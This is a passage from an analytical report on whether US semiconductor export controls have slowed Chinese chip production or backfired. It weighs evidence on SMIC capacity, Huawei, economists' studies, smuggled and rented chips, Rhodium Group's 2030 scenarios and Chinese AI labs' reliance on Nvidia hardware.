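China was spending heavily on chipmaking long before the controls, so the spending doesn't prove that they backfired either. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites a 2006 government plan that called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. It also notes that the toolmaker NAURA received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the first broad controls. China's main state chip fund raised $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024, according to Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* The 2019 round was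 about a third larger than the first, and the 2024 round was nearly two-thirds larger than the second. That could mean the controls sped up the spending, but three figures aren't enough to establish a cause.

Timing also makes the comparison harder. BIS issued its first broad controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies around the world then began to spend far more on AI chips, so Chinese investment would probably have risen without any controls. Some important restrictions also came earlier. ASML's EUV machines never reached China, and in 2020 Huawei lost access to TSMC and BIS added SMIC to its Entity List. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss the effects of all three.

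### Where production has been slower

The controls' clearest effect is on process nodes. US auditors put China's best plants only about one generation behind in 2002 and 2008, but SMIC's best process now has about half the transistor density of TSMC's. Feith calls EUV lithography the clearest example of a control that worked. SMIC prints the same layer several times, which it probably wouldn't do if it could buy an EUV machine. It is less certain how far SMIC would have advanced with EUV machines, since Intel and Samsung could buy them and still fell behind TSMC.

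CSIS's sources described a shortage of American machines at SMIC's 7 nm plant. This is also quite persuasive evidence that the controls slowed Chinese chipmaking, because a lack of money or skilled engineers wouldn't explain why the plant had Dutch machines to spare. But SMIC got the missing equipment from other Chinese chipmakers within months, so the controls seem to have delayed the plant's expansion rather than prevented it.

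China's advanced chipmaking capacity has kept growing. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to go from 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) argues that China's several hundred DUV machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end dies in 2026. It argues that the controls have been too loose to stop large-scale production, and calls for the US and its allies to restrict older machines and stop servicing the ones already in China.

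Those dies still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT was preparing to make HBM3E in late 2026 despite its poor yield, which suggests that the December 2024 control on HBM has hurt Chinese chipmaking. The control probably didn't cause the low yield, but it has made CXMT's customers much more dependent on a process that isn't ready.

McGuire looks at total computing power instead. In his high case, Huawei makes five times as many AI chips in 2027 as in 2025, but the total computing power of those chips falls from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total to 2 per cent. That is good evidence that Huawei isn't catching up. It is weaker evidence that the controls are holding Huawei back, because the percentage falls when Nvidia grows faster than Huawei, and Nvidia's growth depends mostly on TSMC, its own engineers and its customers' budgets.

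Feith also cites Chinese companies' complaints about shortages, and their efforts to smuggle chips, as signs that the controls are working. The complaints and smuggling show that Chinese companies want many more good chips than they can get, but not how many chips China's plants would have made without the controls.

### The case that the controls backfired

Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose supporters include corporations. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026), he argues that Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology five years earlier, but turned to domestic suppliers because no company can build a billion-dollar business on chips that the next administration might withhold. He says Huawei gained the most and expanded its research and production. Castro accepts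 that the controls have caused delays and forced Chinese companies to use worse technology, but he expects the controls to produce a stronger competitor in the long run.

After Huawei lost access to TSMC, it needed another foundry, and SMIC gained a large customer for its most advanced process. Guaranteed orders make it easier for SMIC to justify a new plant. Brookings' *Ball game's over* describes the Mate 60 Pro phone, with its SMIC processor, as part of Huawei's recovery from the American ban.

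The usual reply to Castro is that more orders can't raise Huawei's output because Huawei already can't fill the ones it has. This is right for a year or two, but it doesn't really rebut Castro's long-term argument, because over a longer period Huawei can spend the revenue on tools, engineers and suppliers.

Beijing also creates much of the guaranteed demand. According to the opinion newsletter *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), Shanghai and other cities have begun to require state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from domestic suppliers, though the newsletter's opening section gives no source for this. Beijing also kept out most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell. American controls may have convinced Chinese officials that they needed such policies, but by 2026 loosening the controls wasn't enough to reverse them.

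Procurement rules may matter even more for chipmaking tools. A new machine improves largely through use in a working plant, where engineers find its faults. When SMIC could buy proven American machines, it had little reason to risk its yield on a Chinese one. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls' main effect has been to speed up the use of Chinese equipment and products. It reports that the Chinese government has told companies to buy domestic chips and tools even when foreign ones are better. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* calls the immediate replacement of foreign chipmaking tools Beijing's top industrial priority. Switching to inferior domestic tools could lower China's chip output at first but still improve its toolmakers by 2030.

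Market share is a poor measure of whether the controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking, because Chinese suppliers' share can rise without any increase in their production. UBS expects them to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. But if all foreign supply had stopped in 2025 and Chinese production had stayed the same, their share would have risen to 100 per cent while Chinese customers got far fewer chips.

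The growth of Chinese software is harder to dismiss. Developers who once wrote only for Nvidia's CUDA now adapt their programs to Huawei's chips. Tao reports that vLLM Ascend, an open-source project for running models on Huawei's chips, supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend systems. This work makes each chip more useful, though it doesn't increase SMIC's output. Developers would still know how to write for Huawei's chips if Washington relaxed its rules.

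Many supporters of controls accept that China will eventually have its own AI chip industry. James Sanders, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told The Cipher Brief that it probably will, and that the real question is whether to equip China to compete now. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington research group, said the controls buy time. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has set a goal of more than 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028, which Rasser called "not credible" for leading-edge chips. Castro and Rasser therefore disagree mainly about how long China will take and whether the delay justifies the controls.

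### What the statistical studies found

Several economists have tried to estimate the controls' effect by comparing affected companies or products with ones the controls didn't affect. They measure how much the affected group changed, then subtract the change in the unaffected group over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed by similar amounts without the controls.

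*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examined 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List, using data from 2012 to 2024. The three researchers work at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. On average, listing reduced a company's revenue by 58 per cent, its employment by 33 per cent and its total assets by 36 per cent. They found no significant effect on profit or on solvency, a measure of financial health. Revenue fell faster in electronics and computing than in other industries.

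These effects are large, but they don't directly measure the change in chip production. The sample covers many industries, and the average listed company had revenue of only about ¥700 million (roughly $100 million) before its listing. Huawei earned about 75 times as much from AI processors alone in 2025. The researchers also found no significant fall in tangible fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, which determine what a chip plant can produce. They needed at least three years of data after each listing, so the sample leaves out companies that closed quickly. They couldn't see whether a listed company had moved its business to a new affiliate, which would make the loss of revenue look larger than it was.

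Research on innovation gives a different picture. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 US rule on goods with military uses. BIS had planned to control 77 categories of product but dropped 18 after a review. The economists compared Chinese importers of the controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones:

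- The value of controlled goods that affected companies imported from the US fell by 89.5 per cent.
- Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other suppliers didn't fill the gap.
- Their research spending rose by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent.
- Their Chinese suppliers of controlled goods filed more than four times as many patents related to those goods.

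The supplier result is close to what Castro describes. But the 2007 rule was much narrower than today's, and Chinese companies could still buy most foreign chipmaking tools while they did their research. A patent also doesn't show that a plant can make the product in volume at a reasonable yield.

Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, also found more patents and research spending after companies were added to the Entity List, using data on companies traded on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. Other economists have found fewer patents, or no rise in research spending. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), which studies the exchange of technology, estimates that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields compared with unrestricted ones. Chinese companies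 also filed fewer patents abroad.

A company can shrink and invent more at the same time, so the MITRE results don't contradict the patent studies. A Chinese toolmaker might lose its American parts and half its sales this year but have a better machine in 2032 because of the research it had to do.

Of the available studies, *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper by Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), comes closest to measuring the controls' effect on chip plants, but it covers trade. Using monthly export data from January 2017 to August 2024, the researchers found that the controls cut US chip exports to China by 21 per cent but had no significant effect on US exports of chipmaking tools. Tool exports to China from other countries rose by 66 per cent, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139 per cent for the European Union and 65 per cent for Japan, while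 Taiwan's tool exports fell.

So during those years China replaced some American tools with European and Japanese ones, and may have bought others early because it feared that allied governments would soon restrict them too. The trade data don't separate machines for 7 nm chips from machines for car chips, so they don't show how much the increase helped SMIC's advanced plants. Bonnet and colleagues found no large or lasting fall in China's share of world chip production, but that share includes older chips that the controls were never meant to stop.

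### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies can also use chips made elsewhere. Feith cites a smuggling estimate whose highest figure is more than five times its lowest, which makes it about as uncertain as the estimates of Huawei's 2025 output. Criminal cases give some idea of how smugglers work. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia.

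Chinese companies can use chips abroad without smuggling them by renting. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 newsletter article, estimates that chips rented abroad provide about a fifth of China's computing power. In April ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third, but it lowered the figure after building a new model. It still estimates that rented chips provide a third of the computing power in clusters large enough to train the most advanced AI, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Huawei's total production in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates at 880,000 H100-equivalents.

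Most of the overseas computing power that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put another 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

ChinaTalk estimates how long the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres will delay Chinese companies in reaching a given level of computing power. It expects a delay of slightly more than a month by the end of 2028 for every tenth of the rented computing power that the rule stops, so a six-month delay would require stopping roughly half. The exemption for recommendation systems could weaken the rule, because DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance.

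These developments affect who wants SMIC's chips, but not how many it can make today. Alibaba expects to train its Qwen models increasingly on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, according to Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk cites a *Financial Times* report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause chip shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. If these companies move their designs to SMIC, they will compete with Huawei for the same wafers. China could then have fewer AI chips in 2027 and a stronger reason to build more chip plants.

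### Two scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group's two scenarios combine domestic and foreign supply. Under the looser policy, in which Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud companies, the American advantage over China in computing power peaks at 7 times in 2027. It then falls to 5 or 3 times by 2030, depending on how quickly Chinese chip production grows. Under strict controls, the advantage reaches 12 times in 2027, then 17 or 5 times by 2030.

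It is easier to see why domestic production matters so much if the ratios are turned around. For every 100 units of computing power in the US, Chinese firms would have roughly:

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, slow growth in Chinese production | 2030, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 14 | 20 | 33 |
| Strict | 8 | 6 | 20 |

Fast growth in production adds about 13 or 14 units by 2030 under either policy. This raises Chinese firms' total by two-thirds under the looser policy, where they would otherwise have 20 units, and more than triples it under the strict one, where they would have 6. The two increases are only approximately equal, because the ratios are rounded and the US total may differ a little between the scenarios. Production makes less difference in 2027 because new plants and memory lines take years to build.

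The table also allows a rough test of the claim that strict controls backfire. If strict controls were the only reason Chinese production grew quickly, the US would have a 5 to 1 advantage in 2030, the same as under the looser policy with slow growth. The controls would have given the US a bigger lead for a few years, but not in 2030. If they caused only half of the extra growth, Chinese firms would have about 13 units and the US advantage would be nearly 8 to 1. So on Rhodium's numbers, the backfire argument holds by 2030 only if the controls explain almost all of the difference between slow and fast growth. The argument could become stronger after 2030, because a Chinese industry with its own tools could continue to grow.

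Rhodium thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will most likely keep the US from committing to either policy. Beijing would continue to pursue self-reliance anyway.

### Chinese AI models

DeepSeek built its January 2025 model, R1, and R1's predecessor, V3, with Nvidia's export-compliant H800 chips, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out. R1 showed that a Chinese lab could do a great deal with slightly restricted American chips. Defence24 treats the model as evidence that the controls failed, but R1 wasn't a test of what SMIC could make.

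The same is probably true of many later models. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that four Chinese labs used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. The labs could only have rented or smuggled those chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. Huawei's chips have made more progress in running finished models. Jordamøn reports that the Ascend 950PR runs DeepSeek's V4.

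Chinese labs can stay close behind even with much less computing power. Sanders explains that the most advanced models need more and more computing power, while the amount needed to reach any given level of ability falls over time. A lab that follows can therefore match last year's best model with fairly little. Chinese labs have also worked hard on efficiency. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan said they had to, because of the chip controls and their much smaller access to capital. A Chinese model could therefore fall behind for lack of money as well as lack of chips.

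The tighter rules on renting may hurt smaller labs most. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips and other businesses to pay for more, according to Hindustan Times. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai don't make a profit and have to keep releasing new models to raise money.
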